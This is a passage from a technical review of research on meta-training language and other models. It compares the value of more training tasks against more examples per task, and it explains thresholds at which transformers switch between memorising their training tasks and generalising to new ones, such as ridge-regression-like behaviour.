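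On its third attempt, an 8-billion-weight model trained this way solved 55% of the mazes and 59% of the Mastermind puzzles, up from 22% and 27% before training. As a control, the researchers trained another copy on the same five games but rewarded it for single attempts. It solved 45% of the mazes and 21% of the Mastermind puzzles. Both runs used the same games and the same number of versions, so the difference came from practice at learning from earlier attempts. Min and colleagues similarly found that training on many tasks without demonstrations did not help their model.

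Of these two reinforcement-learning experiments, only RLVE varies the number of environments, and neither varies the number of problems per environment. The ORBIT researchers name a larger and more diverse set of environments as the natural next step. A shortage of problems probably did not hold their model back, because the run would have used about 1,600 of the 2,560 available game versions. Each of its 100 training steps used 64 sequences of attempts, four per version.

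### Where examples per task still matter

| Study | T | N | Prompt in the test | Did variety rise with T? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | up to 757 | varied, plateau at 64 | definition and 2 demonstrations | yes |
| Wei and colleagues | 1 to 7 clusters | not varied | instruction | yes |
| Iyer and colleagues | 16 to 1,531 | not varied | instruction, with 0 or 5 demonstrations | yes |
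| Li and colleagues | 1 to 12 datasets | uneven, not controlled | with and without demonstrations | in subject, not in type |
| Zeng and colleagues | 1 to 256 | unlimited | problem stated in words | yes |

All five studies found that adding tasks improves performance on unseen ones, though adding more tasks made from web tables did not help. Because the studies used very different models, kinds of training and ways of testing, the pattern is unlikely to come from a quirk of one benchmark, as the LAMA result might have. The evidence on N is narrower, because only Wang and colleagues deliberately varied it, on one model, and none of the five reduced T and N together.

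These results all concern tasks the model was not trained on. On the training tasks themselves, Iyer and colleagues' scores (last column) stay at about 44 or 45 as the number of tasks grows from 16 to 1,531. To improve on a particular task, a model needs more examples of that task, and an experiment by Wei and colleagues gives an idea of how much they help.

"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" tested FLAN with prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a short string of numbers to place in front of every prompt for one task. The test covered each of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, once with 32 examples and once with the full training set. FLAN averaged 78.1 with 32 examples and 87.4 with the full set. The additional examples therefore raised the average by about 9 points on the tasks they came from, a far larger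 effect than extra examples had on unseen tasks in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

In the same test, the model without instruction training averaged 63.8 with 32 examples and 79.2 with the full training sets, only slightly more than FLAN had reached with 32. The researchers had kept all similar tasks out of FLAN's earlier training, so its advantage came from training on other kinds of task. That training raised the 32-example average nearly as much as using the full training sets did for the original model.

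## If the amount of data is fixed, how should it be split between tasks and examples?

In most of the experiments so far, collections with more tasks also had more data in total. When the total is fixed, each added task leaves fewer examples for the others. Simple statistics and most experiments support spreading the data over many tasks, but with too many tasks, each has too few examples to be useful.

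### A calculation with schools and pupils

Suppose a researcher wants to know the average reading score in a country and tests N pupils in each of T schools. The estimate can be off because the chosen schools happen to be better or worse than most, or because the chosen pupils are not typical of their school. Let a be the variance between schools and b the variance among the pupils of one school. The expected squared error is then

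$$\text{error}=\frac{a}{T}+\frac{b}{TN}$$

For meta-training, read "task" for school and "example" for pupil. The quantity to estimate is whatever the tasks have in common, since that is what a model can use on a new task. With a = 1, b = 4 and a collection about the size of Huang and colleagues', the formula gives:

| T | N | a/T | b/(TN) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 384 | 0.0313 | 0.0003 | 0.0316 |
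| 32 | 48 | 0.0313 | 0.0026 | 0.0339 |
| 4 | 384 | 0.2500 | 0.0026 | 0.253 |
| 256 | 48 | 0.0039 | 0.0003 | 0.0042 |

Cutting the examples to an eighth raises the error by 7%, while cutting the tasks to an eighth makes it eight times as large. Tasks are like schools, and examples are like their pupils. Testing more pupils at the same schools reduces only the error from differences between pupils, because it doesn't show how other schools differ. Adding a school reduces this error and the error from differences between schools, since it brings new pupils with it.

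When the budget TN is fixed, the second term is constant, and only a/T depends on how the data is split. The last row of the table has the same 12,288 examples as the first, spread over eight times as many tasks, and its error is less than a seventh as large.

This is a statistical analogy. A transformer, the type of network behind these language models, does not compute an average over its tasks. The values of a and b are invented, and they give a much larger contrast between the two cuts than Huang and colleagues found, although accuracy does not necessarily change in proportion to squared error.

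### When extra examples are worth more than extra tasks

The advantage of more tasks over more examples per task shrinks when the tasks are nearly alike or the examples are very noisy. With a = 0.001 instead of 1, cutting the examples to an eighth multiplies the error by 7.4, almost as much as cutting the tasks to an eighth. However, the formula never favours fewer tasks, because it leaves out the work of creating new ones.

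In practice, someone has to find or invent each task, write its instructions and check its answers. Suppose this costs as much as c examples, so that the whole collection costs T(c + N). For a fixed total cost, the error is then proportional to

$$(c+N)\left(a+\frac{b}{N}\right)=ac+b+aN+\frac{bc}{N}$$

Only the last two terms depend on N, and their sum is smallest at N = √(bc/a). With a = 1, b = 4 and c = 100, the best N is 20. If the tasks are a hundred times more alike (a = 0.01) or the examples a hundred times noisier (b = 400), the best N rises to 200. In either case, someone who starts with 20 examples per task should use more examples per task and fewer tasks.

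Each task must also have enough examples to fill a prompt, so tasks with 10 examples are no use for 16-shot training, no matter how many tasks there are.

*Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues, 2023) works out how small N can be for one family of yes-or-no tasks. Each input is a list of d numbers. All the tasks share an unknown rule that reduces these to r numbers, and each task separates yes from no with its own flat boundary in the r-dimensional space. Meta-training has to find the shared rule.

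They proved that r + 1 examples per task are too few, however many tasks there are, and that r + 2 are enough. When r = 1, the condensed examples are points on a line, and each task cuts the line in one place, with yes on one side and no on the other. Two points always fit some cut, whatever their labels, so they give no evidence about the condensing rule. Three points labelled yes, no, yes in that order fit no cut, so any rule that puts them in that order must be wrong.

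At this minimum of r + 2 examples per task, the number of tasks in the proof grows exponentially with r. With a larger N, it grows only with the square of r. For r = 5 and an allowed error of 10%, the formulas, ignoring constants, give about 3.4 billion × dr² tasks of 7 examples, or 10,000 × dr² tasks of about 1,150 examples. The larger N would need roughly 2,000 times less data in total. These are upper bounds, so the true gap may be much smaller, but they suggest that using the fewest possible examples per task could waste data.

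### Dividing a budget between image tasks

Cioba, Bromberg and colleagues (2021), in *How to Distribute Data across Tasks for Meta-learning?*, fixed the total number of labelled examples and varied the split. They used MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which looks for starting weights from which a model can learn a new task in a few updates. It works as follows:

1. Take a training task and divide its examples into two halves.
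2. Copy the starting weights and adjust the copy on one half of the examples.
3. Measure the adjusted copy's error on the other half.
4. Change the starting weights so that this error falls, averaged over the tasks.

For a new task, MAML performs only the adjustment in step 2. The examples for that step act like demonstrations, except that MAML learns from them by changing the model's weights.

Cioba and colleagues analysed linear regression mathematically. In each task, the output is a weighted sum of p inputs plus noise, and the weights differ from task to task around a common centre. They proved that, for large data budgets and small adjustment steps, the best number of examples per task, N, is a fixed multiple of p regardless of the budget. If the budget doubles, the number of tasks should therefore double and N should stay the same. They also proved, under a condition on how the error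 varies with the split, that equally difficult tasks should get equal numbers of examples.

For inputs with a variance of 1, their approximation for the best number of examples in each half is

$$n^*\approx\left[2\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\nu^2}\right)\right]^{1/3}\alpha^{4/3}\,p$$

Here σ² is the noise in the outputs, ν² measures how far the tasks scatter around their centre, and α is the size of the adjustment step. The best number of examples per task rises when the examples are noisier or the tasks are more similar, but the effect is weak. Raising σ² from zero to ν² increases the best number by 26%.

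The schools calculation has no such optimum when adding tasks takes no extra resources, probably because it has no equivalent of the adjustment in step 2. With only a few examples, that adjustment mostly follows noise, so the task is a poor guide to which starting weights are good.

The researchers then trained small image-recognition networks on the photo datasets CIFAR-FS and mini-ImageNet. Each task was to tell five categories apart, and the tests gave five examples of each. When the total amount of data was large, the best number of training examples settled at about 7 per category on CIFAR-FS and 10 on mini-ImageNet, or 35 and 50 per task. When the total was small, it was about 20 per category on CIFAR-FS and 5 on mini-ImageNet. For fitting wave-shaped curves, the best number rose with the total amount of data and settled at about 150 per task.

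The accuracy curves were noisy and flattened as the amount of data grew, so with plenty of data a moderately wrong N lowers accuracy only slightly. Choosing N well matters more when data is scarce, but the best N is also least stable then.

Cioba and colleagues made some of the CIFAR-FS tasks harder, either by giving 20% of the images a random label or by drawing all five categories from the same broad group, such as animals. When they trained and tested on hard tasks alone, the best number of examples per task was higher than for easy tasks, even though this left fewer tasks. When they trained on 333 easy and 333 hard tasks together, accuracy was slightly higher if the easy tasks got more of the examples. They suggest that skills learned on easy tasks transfer to hard ones, and that learning those skills on easy tasks takes less data.

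These optima probably do not carry over to language models. MAML needs enough examples in each task to adjust the weights, whereas in-context learning does not change them. New image tasks are also easy to make, because any five training categories form one, and they are much more alike than translation and arithmetic are. The more general result, that the best N depends on the kind of task and not on the size of the budget, is more likely to carry over. It is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that extra examples stopped helping beyond 64 per task, although they did not hold the total fixed.

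### A million examples of string rewriting

In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) ran a cleaner test of the trade-off on text. They trained small six-layer transformers from scratch to apply a rewriting rule to the first match in a string of letters. The prompt contains both the rule and the string. For the rule "ab → xyz" and the string "ccabdab", the answer is "ccxyzdab". The strings in the experiments had 50 letters and the patterns had 20.

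Each rule counts as a task. The total was always a million examples, so training on 300 rules meant about 3,300 examples per rule, and training on 100,000 rules would mean 10. Every run went through its data 50 times, so all the models got the same amount of training. The researchers then tested them on 100,000 examples with new rules.

Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, although they had thousands of examples of each training rule. Accuracy changed abruptly at around 400 rules. Models trained on 1,000 or more always generalised, even with only a handful of strings per rule.

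The schools formula implies steady improvement with each added task, so it misses this threshold. A sharp change also appears in mathematical models of in-context learning, and *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) locates it at a critical level of task diversity.

These prompts state the rule outright, so the experiment tests instruction following rather than learning from demonstrations. N could fall so low without harm because one example is enough to make a training prompt. A 16-shot version would need at least 17 strings per rule, 16 as demonstrations and one as the query.

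The threshold also depends on how varied the examples are. In a further test, the pattern could occur between 1 and 20 times in a string. A model trained on 1,000 rules scored 41% when the pattern occurred once in each training string, and 94% when the training strings had a mixture of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 occurrences. With 500 rules, the mixture raised the score from 0 to 62%. More varied examples therefore partly made up for having fewer rules, but with 200 rules the model scored 0 whichever examples it was trained on.

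A large number of rules was not always enough either. Zhang and colleagues trained models on rules whose patterns took one of three regular forms: repeated letters (aaabbbccc), repeated groups (abcabc) or mirrored groups (abccbaabc). Models trained on one form could handle new rules of the same form but scored zero on less regular patterns. Mixing all three forms helped, but only with more than 500 rules, and mixing just repeated letters and repeated groups did not help.

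Real collections rarely have equal numbers of examples per task, so the researchers also gave a few rules most of the data and the rest very little. With 1,000 rules, accuracy on new rules fell steeply once the division became too uneven, but with 10,000 or 100,000 rules it hardly changed. An uneven division has much the same effect as training on fewer rules, because rules with almost no examples contribute little. A collection with far more rules than the threshold can lose some of them with little effect on accuracy.

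The last experiment used a harder task because its pretrained model, Llama-2 7B, can already replace text. The model had to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the new word by shifting each letter a given number of places in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, "table" becomes "wdeoh". In 40% of cases, the word to replace was not in the sentence, and the right answer was to leave the sentence unchanged.

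The training data totaled 40,000 sentences. With few instructions, the model solved only the cases where nothing had to change, but with more it learned to replace and encrypt new words. At 9,000 instructions, each had between four and five sentences, and discarding half of the data did harm only when it was done unevenly. Even with pretraining, the model needed many tasks, at least to learn a skill it did not already have.

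### Fixed numbers of prompts in simplified transformers

Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, studied the same trade-off for learning from demonstrations. Their models have a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different places in the prompt. Each demonstration is an input x of d numbers with an output

$$y=\sigma_*\!\left(\frac{a\cdot x}{\sqrt{d}}\right)+\text{noise}$$

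The vector a, a direction in d-dimensional space, defines the task. The curve σ* is the same for every task. To answer a new question, the model has to infer the direction from the demonstrations.

The comparison was between a kernel learner and a feature learner. The kernel learner uses a fixed formula to expand each input into a longer list of features before the attention layer. The feature learner applies attention to the raw inputs and learns the curve afterwards. With d = 24, the kernel learner has about 104,000 attention weights and the feature learner has 576.

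One experiment kept the total at 1.2 million prompts of 768 demonstrations and raised the number of training tasks from 24 to 192, so the number of prompts per task fell from 50,000 to 6,250. Errors on unseen tasks fell for both the kernel learner and the feature learner. On the training tasks, the kernel learner got worse, while the feature learner's errors changed little.

When prompts are long and unlimited in number, the theory predicts that the kernel learner's error on its training tasks is about T (the number of tasks) divided by the number of demonstrations, or 0.03 for 24 tasks. The feature learner's error stays at about 0.05 once T reaches d, so the kernel learner is better on the training tasks only up to about 40 tasks. The kernel learner's many weights probably let it exploit the particular directions in a small set of tasks, which becomes harder with each added task.

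In a separate experiment, Gu and colleagues kept T at 24 with d = 32 and added prompts instead. With 1.2 million prompts, both learners had errors below 0.05 on the training tasks. On unseen tasks, the errors were 0.35 for the feature learner and 0.66 for the kernel learner, on a scale where always guessing the average gives 1. According to the theory, these errors would be almost the same with unlimited prompts, at 0.36 and 0.67. This remaining error resembles the a/T term in the schools calculation, which more data per school cannot reduce. It arises partly because 24 directions cannot span a 32-dimensional space.

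The predictions come from the replica method, a technique from physics that is not fully rigorous, but simulations matched them closely. However, the experiments do not test what happens when examples are scarce. Every prompt had new inputs, so even with 192 tasks, each task had nearly 5 million examples.

According to the theory, when tasks and prompts are unlimited and test prompts have a fixed length, both learners do best if training prompts contain the same number of demonstrations as test prompts. Adding more demonstrations per prompt uses up data without improving the result.

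### How many tasks and examples are enough for linear classification

Magen and Vardi (2025) proved how much data is enough for a similar one-layer model in *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification*. In each of their tasks, the examples form two round clouds of points in d-dimensional space, one for each answer, centred on opposite sides of the origin. The centres differ between tasks but all lie in the same r-dimensional subspace, which the model has to discover. Let R be the distance from the origin to a centre, and let s = R/√d be the strength of the signal relative to the noise.

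Ignoring constants and logarithms, training on about r/s² tasks with 1/s² examples each is enough for the model to learn a new task from about r/R⁴ demonstrations. Any method that has only the new task's examples needs about d/R⁴, which is d/r times as many. That ratio is about 17 in the simulations, where d was 500 and r was 30. After 20,000 training tasks, the model nearly matched a method given the shared subspace in advance.

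These amounts have r times as many tasks as examples per task. Noisier data raises T and N by the same factor, whereas in the schools calculation more examples of the same tasks can compensate for noise. The difference probably arises because each task supplies a single training prompt with one question to answer, so extra examples make the prompt longer without adding questions.

Magen and Vardi show that these amounts are sufficient, but not that they are the smallest possible. They leave open the exact trade-off between tasks and examples, and whether it differs between transformers and other methods.

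### Fixed training time

A project can also run out of computing time before it runs out of data. Adding tasks then reduces the training each one gets, and two experiments from late 2026 suggest that this can cancel the benefit of having more tasks.

In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 whole-number tasks, such as addition, multiplication and finding a remainder. Every run had 20,000 steps of 64 examples, so each task got about 160,000 examples in the 8-task run and 80,000 in the 16-task run. They then used fine-tuning, not in-context learning, to teach the models a new task, subtracting 1 from a number, with 20 examples.

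The 8-task model scored 72% on the new task, while the 16-task model scored 21%, even though it was trained on the same eight tasks plus eight more. Accuracy on addition, which was in both collections, fell from 86% with 8 tasks to 35% with 16. Training the 16-task model for twice as long, so that each task got as many examples as before, raised its score on the new task only to 36%. Having fewer examples per task therefore explains only part of the drop. Much of the 8-task model's success came from one closely related training task, adding 1 to a number. Without that task, it scored 17%.

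Meng and colleagues fitted a simple linear formula to each model's internal activations to see how well it could predict the answers to tasks outside the training set. The fit improved from 0.20 after training on one task to 0.37 after training on 16, where 1 is perfect. The 16-task model's activations held more information about new tasks, even though the model did not turn that information into correct answers after 20 examples.

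*MESA* (2026), an evaluation of robot control, tested whether training on 736 extra tasks, with 10 recorded demonstrations each, improved two pretrained models, π0 and π0.5. It kept the total computing fixed and found no consistent gain. π0's success rate rose from 42.2% to 54.4% on one set of tests about the positions of objects, but fell from 11.6% to 8.7% on another about new categories of object. None of the changes for π0.5 was statistically significant. The extra tasks involved the same actions as the original training tasks with different objects, so they may have been too similar to teach the models much.

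## Why does a model need many tasks before it can learn new ones?

Zhang and colleagues' transformers needed to train on several hundred rewriting rules before they could apply new ones. One possible reason is that a model with few training tasks can score well just by recognising which of them a prompt comes from, but that doesn't help with a new task. Language experiments make this hard to check, because nobody can write down how a perfect recogniser of language tasks would answer a given prompt. Linear regression has exact formulas for the perfect answers, so many researchers use it to study the question.

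### Two ways to answer a prompt

In in-context linear regression, a task is a hidden weight vector w, a list of D numbers (unrelated to the model's own weights). Each demonstration pairs an input x, also a list of D numbers, with an output

$$y = w\cdot x + \text{noise}$$

The product w·x multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. If w = (2, −1) and x = (1, 3), the output is −1 plus some noise. The prompt shows k such input-output pairs and one more input, and the model has to predict the missing output. Researchers build the training collection by drawing T vectors at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For the target tasks, they draw new vectors from the same distribution.

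A model can do well on the training tasks by treating every prompt as one of them, which is the memorising solution. It averages the training tasks w₁ to w_T, giving more weight to those that fit the demonstrations better:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{T} q_i\,w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{T} q_i},\qquad q_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(y_j-w_i\cdot x_j\right)^2\right)$$

Here σ² is the noise variance. The sum inside the exponential is task i's total squared error on the demonstrations, so a task that fits them badly gets almost no weight.

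The generalising solution ignores the list of training tasks and estimates w from the demonstrations alone. It is ridge regression, a standard statistical method:

$$\hat w_{\text{gen}}=\left(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I\right)^{-1}X^\top y$$

Each row of X is one demonstration's input, y is the list of outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The σ² term pulls the estimate towards zero when the demonstrations are few or noisy. On average, no method beats ridge regression on new tasks from the normal distribution or beats the memorising solution on tasks from the training list.

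A one-dimensional example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the training tasks are w = +1 and w = −1, and the noise variance is 0.25. The prompt has four demonstrations from a new task, w = 0.3, all with x = 1, and their outputs average 0.3. The question also has x = 1.

The total squared error is 4 × 0.7² = 1.96 for w = +1 and 4 × 1.3² = 6.76 for w = −1, plus the same amount for each from the scatter of the outputs around their average. The difference is 4.8, and dividing it by 2σ² = 0.5 gives 9.6. The memorising solution therefore gives w = +1 e^9.6, or about 15,000, times as much weight as w = −1, and predicts 1.0. Ridge regression predicts 4 × 0.3 / (4 + 0.25) = 0.28.

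If the outputs still average 0.3, the answers depend on the number of demonstrations like this:

| Demonstrations (k) | Memorising solution | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

More demonstrations make the memorising solution worse here, because they shift even more weight to the wrong task. On a training task, the memorising solution does better than ridge regression. If the true task is w = +1 and noise lowers the average of the four outputs to 0.8, the memorising solution still gives 1.00, while ridge regression gives 0.75.

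The difference between the two solutions also depends on the number of training tasks, T. With extra training tasks at 0.2 and 0.4, the memorising solution would give 0.31 in the first example. The two solutions agree everywhere given enough random tasks, but filling the space between tasks takes a very large number of tasks in eight dimensions instead of one.

### Where the behaviour changes

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested which solution a transformer learns as the number of training tasks, T, grows. They trained transformers from scratch on up to 2²⁰ (about a million) regression tasks, each with eight weights and a noise variance of 0.25, using up to 16 demonstrations per prompt. Every run used 128 million prompts (500,000 steps of 256), each with new inputs and new noise.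 Each task therefore supplied two million prompts when T was 64 and about 120 when T was a million.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the model's error closely matched that of the memorising solution, so it did very well on training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved gradually towards ridge regression, doing much better than the memorising solution on new tasks but worse on the training tasks.

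The researchers repeated the training with two and four times as many prompts per step to find out whether this gradual change hid a sharper one. The extra prompts moved the models' predictions further from those of ridge regression when there were 1,024 to 16,384 training tasks, but closer when there were 32,768 or more. The threshold was the same when they doubled the number of steps instead.

In the paper, more data for the same tasks made the models worse at learning new ones when there were too few tasks, but better when there were enough.

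A model might also do well on new tasks because it remembers its training tasks only roughly, so that each one also covers similar tasks. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each training task in the memorising solution with a range of similar tasks, choosing the width of the range that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this modified solution. They also tested tasks halfway between two training tasks, where a model trained on 32 tasks did no better than the memorising solution, while one trained on 32,768 did as well as ridge regression.

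The threshold roughly doubled each time the dimension doubled, from about 16,000 tasks with 8 weights to about 65,000 with 32. This growth is slow compared with that of the number of tasks needed to cover the whole space, which rises exponentially with the dimension.

The threshold also depends on the model. A smaller transformer, with 4 layers instead of 8 and half the width, changed its behaviour between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, an eighth of the number for the larger one. It also has about an eighth of the weights (roughly 0.2 million against 1.6 million, by the usual formula for this design). The match may be a coincidence, because widening the larger model further did not raise its threshold. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, lowered the threshold, but the models then made larger errors.

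These thresholds are not targets for meta-training, because the transformers started from random weights. Huang and colleagues' models had already learned from ordinary text, and they improved after training on 30 tasks. Raventós and colleagues add that it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks and count them.

### Why memorising does not always win

Memorising the training tasks always gives a lower training error than ridge regression, however many tasks there are, so it is harder to explain why a transformer ever learns ridge regression than why it memorises.

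Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the need for many tasks as a trade-off between error and complexity. They measure a solution's complexity by the length of a program that carries it out, which they estimate by compressing the program's code and data. A program for the memorising solution has to contain every training task, so 1,024 tasks with eight weights each add 8,192 numbers to it. The program for ridge regression contains none of the tasks, so its length doesn't depend on how many there are.

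In their account, the model's prediction is a weighted average of the two solutions. The memorising solution gets the share 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

$$\eta=\gamma\,s^{\,1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(T)-\Delta K(T)$$

Here s is the number of training steps. ΔL(T) is how much lower the memorising solution's error is on the training tasks, and ΔK(T) is how much more complex it is. The constants γ and α set how fast evidence builds up during training. When η is 0 the two solutions have equal shares, and when η is 3 the memorising solution has 95%.

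Early in training s is small, so the complexity term dominates and the model behaves like ridge regression. As s grows, the error term catches up and the model turns to memorising. Adding tasks delays the switch in two ways, because it makes the memorising solution longer and reduces its advantage in error. The switch comes at

$$s^*=\left(\frac{\Delta K(T)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(T)}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

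If α were 0.5, doubling the extra complexity would make the switch happen four times as late. With enough tasks, the two formulas give nearly the same answers, so ΔL is close to zero and the switch may never happen.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the account on linear regression, a classification task, and a game of balls and urns. In the game, each task is an urn with its own mixture of colours, and the model predicts the next ball from those already drawn. The memorising solution works out which training urn the balls come from, while the generalising solution mainly counts the colours. For each setting they fitted γ, α and an exponent inside ΔK that sets how heavily complexity counts. The resulting formula predicted the models' outputs closely, with an average R² of 0.97 for regression (1 is perfect).

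That is a good fit for so few numbers, but it covers only prompts from the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues also acknowledge that program length is only a rough guide to how hard a solution is to build into a transformer. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, measured complexity from the trained networks themselves and found a similar trade-off. They trained two-layer transformers on 1 to 32,768 regression tasks. With intermediate numbers of tasks, the models first moved towards ridge regression and then began memorising the training tasks, so their error on new tasks fell and then rose.

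The two accounts differ on what happens with very many tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that a model trained on more tasks than the threshold only gets closer to ridge regression as training continues. Wurgaft and colleagues found that, in the balls-and-urns game, models trained on many tasks still drifted slowly towards memorising. If that holds for regression too, the threshold is the number of tasks above which the drift is too slow to notice in a training run of ordinary length.

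### A race between two circuits

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examined the internal workings of a two-layer transformer to see what sets such thresholds. Each of their tasks is a Markov chain, a rule for producing a sequence in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. With ten symbols, a chain is a table of 100 probabilities. The prompt is a long sequence from one chain, and the model has to predict each next symbol.

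The network generalises by finding earlier occurrences of the current symbol and counting what followed them. It memorises by building a summary of the whole sequence that identifies the chain, then using the table for that chain stored in its weights. Gibson and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the summary of a sequence from one chain with the summary of a sequence from another. The network then made predictions for the chain the new summary came from, not the one in the prompt.

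The outcome depended on the number of training chains:

| Training chains (T) | What happens over a long training run |
|---|---|
| below about 94 | the network memorises and never learns to handle new chains |
| about 94 to 7,000 | the network learns to handle new chains, then loses this ability as it memorises |
| above about 7,000 | the network learns to handle new chains and keeps the ability |

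The boundary is at 94 chains because counting and memorising compete during training. The circuit for counting takes about the same time to form whatever the number of chains, while memorising takes longer when there are more chains to store. Whichever develops faster early on receives most of the further training, and the other stalls. When the researchers slowed the counting circuit to test this, the boundary roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by telling the network which chain each sequence came from, the boundary rose tenfold.

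Close to the boundary, chance determines whether a network learns to handle new chains. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with different random starting weights on 94 chains. Some learned to handle new chains early on, others still had not after 50,000 steps, and few fell in between.

The boundary at 7,000 appears to be a limit on what the network can store. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns the summary into predictions cut the limit by a factor of ten. This fits Raventós and colleagues' finding that larger models need more tasks before they can learn new ones. Wurgaft and colleagues found that widening a transformer's layers made it memorise more.

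The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation. The researchers could not train for long enough to be sure that a network would never memorise, so they measured how long the ability to handle new chains lasted when there were fewer chains, and estimated the number at which it would last indefinitely. A separate estimate, from the share of chains that networks had memorised, gave about 5,000.

In the middle range, the best time to stop training is before memorising takes over. Raventós and colleagues found that, with up to 1,024 tasks, their small transformers came closest to ridge regression after a number of steps proportional to T^0.47, where T is the number of tasks. With four times as many tasks, this point came about twice as late. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the time before the switch to memorising grew faster than T, but they measured a later point, when the model is equally far from both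 solutions. Anyone meta-training a language model on a small number of tasks can track its score on held-out tasks and stop when the score no longer improves, as Huang and colleagues did with their five validation relations.

### Generalising on the way to memorising

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, go further and argue that the generalising solution is an unfinished version of the memorising one. The one-dimensional example makes this easier to see. With the training tasks +1 and −1, the memorising formula simplifies to

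$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\tanh\!\left(\frac{S}{\sigma^2}\right),\qquad S=\sum_{j=1}^{k}x_j\,y_j$$

The function tanh rises steeply through zero and levels off at −1 and +1. One-dimensional ridge regression instead divides S = Σxy by Σx² + σ², so its estimate is a straight-line function of S.

Now suppose a model has trained only on +1 and −1 and has so far learned just the best straight-line approximation to the curve. Given the same four demonstrations as before, it answers 0.28, the same as ridge regression. The answers match because the straight-line fit depends only on the mean and variance of the training numbers, and +1 and −1 have mean 0 and variance 1, like the normal distribution. If the model then learns the bends in the curve, its answer rises to 1.00. Further training therefore improves its performance on the training tasks but worsens it on the new one.

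Turnbull and Simon worked out the general case for kernel machines, which, like Gu and colleagues' kernel learner, use fixed features. They learn the simple parts of a function before the complicated ones. On this problem, they first answer with the average of the training tasks, then come close to ridge regression, and finally memorise. In an experiment with a related network, the error on new tasks was lowest after roughly a million prompts and was rising again by ten million.

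If generalising depends on only a few statistics of the training tasks, a handful of well-chosen tasks should be enough. Turnbull and Simon chose four tasks, each with three weights, that averaged zero and spread equally in every direction. A fixed-feature network trained on them predicted new tasks almost perfectly and had not begun to memorise after a billion prompts.

They also tested 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 tasks, each with eight weights. All the sets had the same average and spread but differed in finer statistics, mainly in how far their extremes departed from a normal distribution. The transformers trained on an ordinary random set came close to ridge regression and then memorised the training tasks. Reducing the departure to 30% of its usual size delayed memorising, and removing it kept the transformer generalising for the whole run. Raventós and colleagues' larger model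 needed 16,000 or more tasks to generalise with the same dimension and noise.

Turnbull and Simon conclude that learning new tasks depends on how closely the training tasks follow a normal distribution, not on how many there are. Someone designing regression problems could therefore choose tasks that fit the distribution instead of adding more. This is much less useful for language, where nobody knows which statistics of a task collection to balance. Randomly drawn tasks also match the distribution more closely as their number grows, so adding tasks remains the practical way to improve the match.

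A model too simple to memorise tasks may need far fewer of them. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, proved that a one-layer model with a simplified form of attention comes close to the best ridge regression after training on only a small number of tasks. Turnbull and Simon point out that such models cannot represent the memorising solution. The thousands of tasks in Raventós and colleagues' experiments are therefore probably needed to make memorising too difficult for a network capable of it, rather than to teach a transformer regression.

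Simple models still fail on new tasks when they have very few training prompts. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) derives exact formulas for the error of a similar one-layer model throughout training. Each input had 10 numbers, each prompt had 100 demonstrations, and every prompt came from a different task. With 10 training prompts, the training error fell almost to zero while the error on new tasks rose. With 100 prompts, both errors fell.

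The model has 110 adjustable weights, so 10 prompts leave most of them undetermined. This is ordinary overfitting to individual prompts, with no earlier period of generalising. Because each prompt had its own task, the experiment cannot distinguish the effect of too few tasks from that of too few prompts.

### Fresh prompts for every task

Almost all of these experiments vary the number of tasks (T) and leave the number of examples per task (N) effectively unlimited. Raventós and colleagues did change the number of prompts per task, but every prompt had new inputs and new noise, so no example was repeated. Even with a million tasks, each one supplied about 2,000 different input-output pairs. Training on a language collection usually reuses a limited set of examples for each task. In one of Huang and colleagues' runs, for instance, training reused about 49 examples of each relation.

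The finding that more data hurts below the threshold therefore applies to longer training on fresh data. It does not cover a model trained repeatedly on the same 49 examples. Such a model might memorise the individual answers as well as the tasks.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, include the amount of data per task in their theory, but only as the length of a prompt. They study a transformer that gives every demonstration equal attention, and each training prompt brings a new task. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the error that comes from limited training data is at most about

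$$\frac{m}{kT}+\frac{1}{T}$$

Here m is the number of features the model learns. The expression has the same form as the error in the schools calculation, with demonstrations in place of pupils. If m is 100, the bound is 11/T with 10 demonstrations, 2/T with 100 and 1.1/T with 1,000. This is an upper limit, not a measured error. Because each task appears in only one prompt, the bound also does not show what more prompts from the same task would add.

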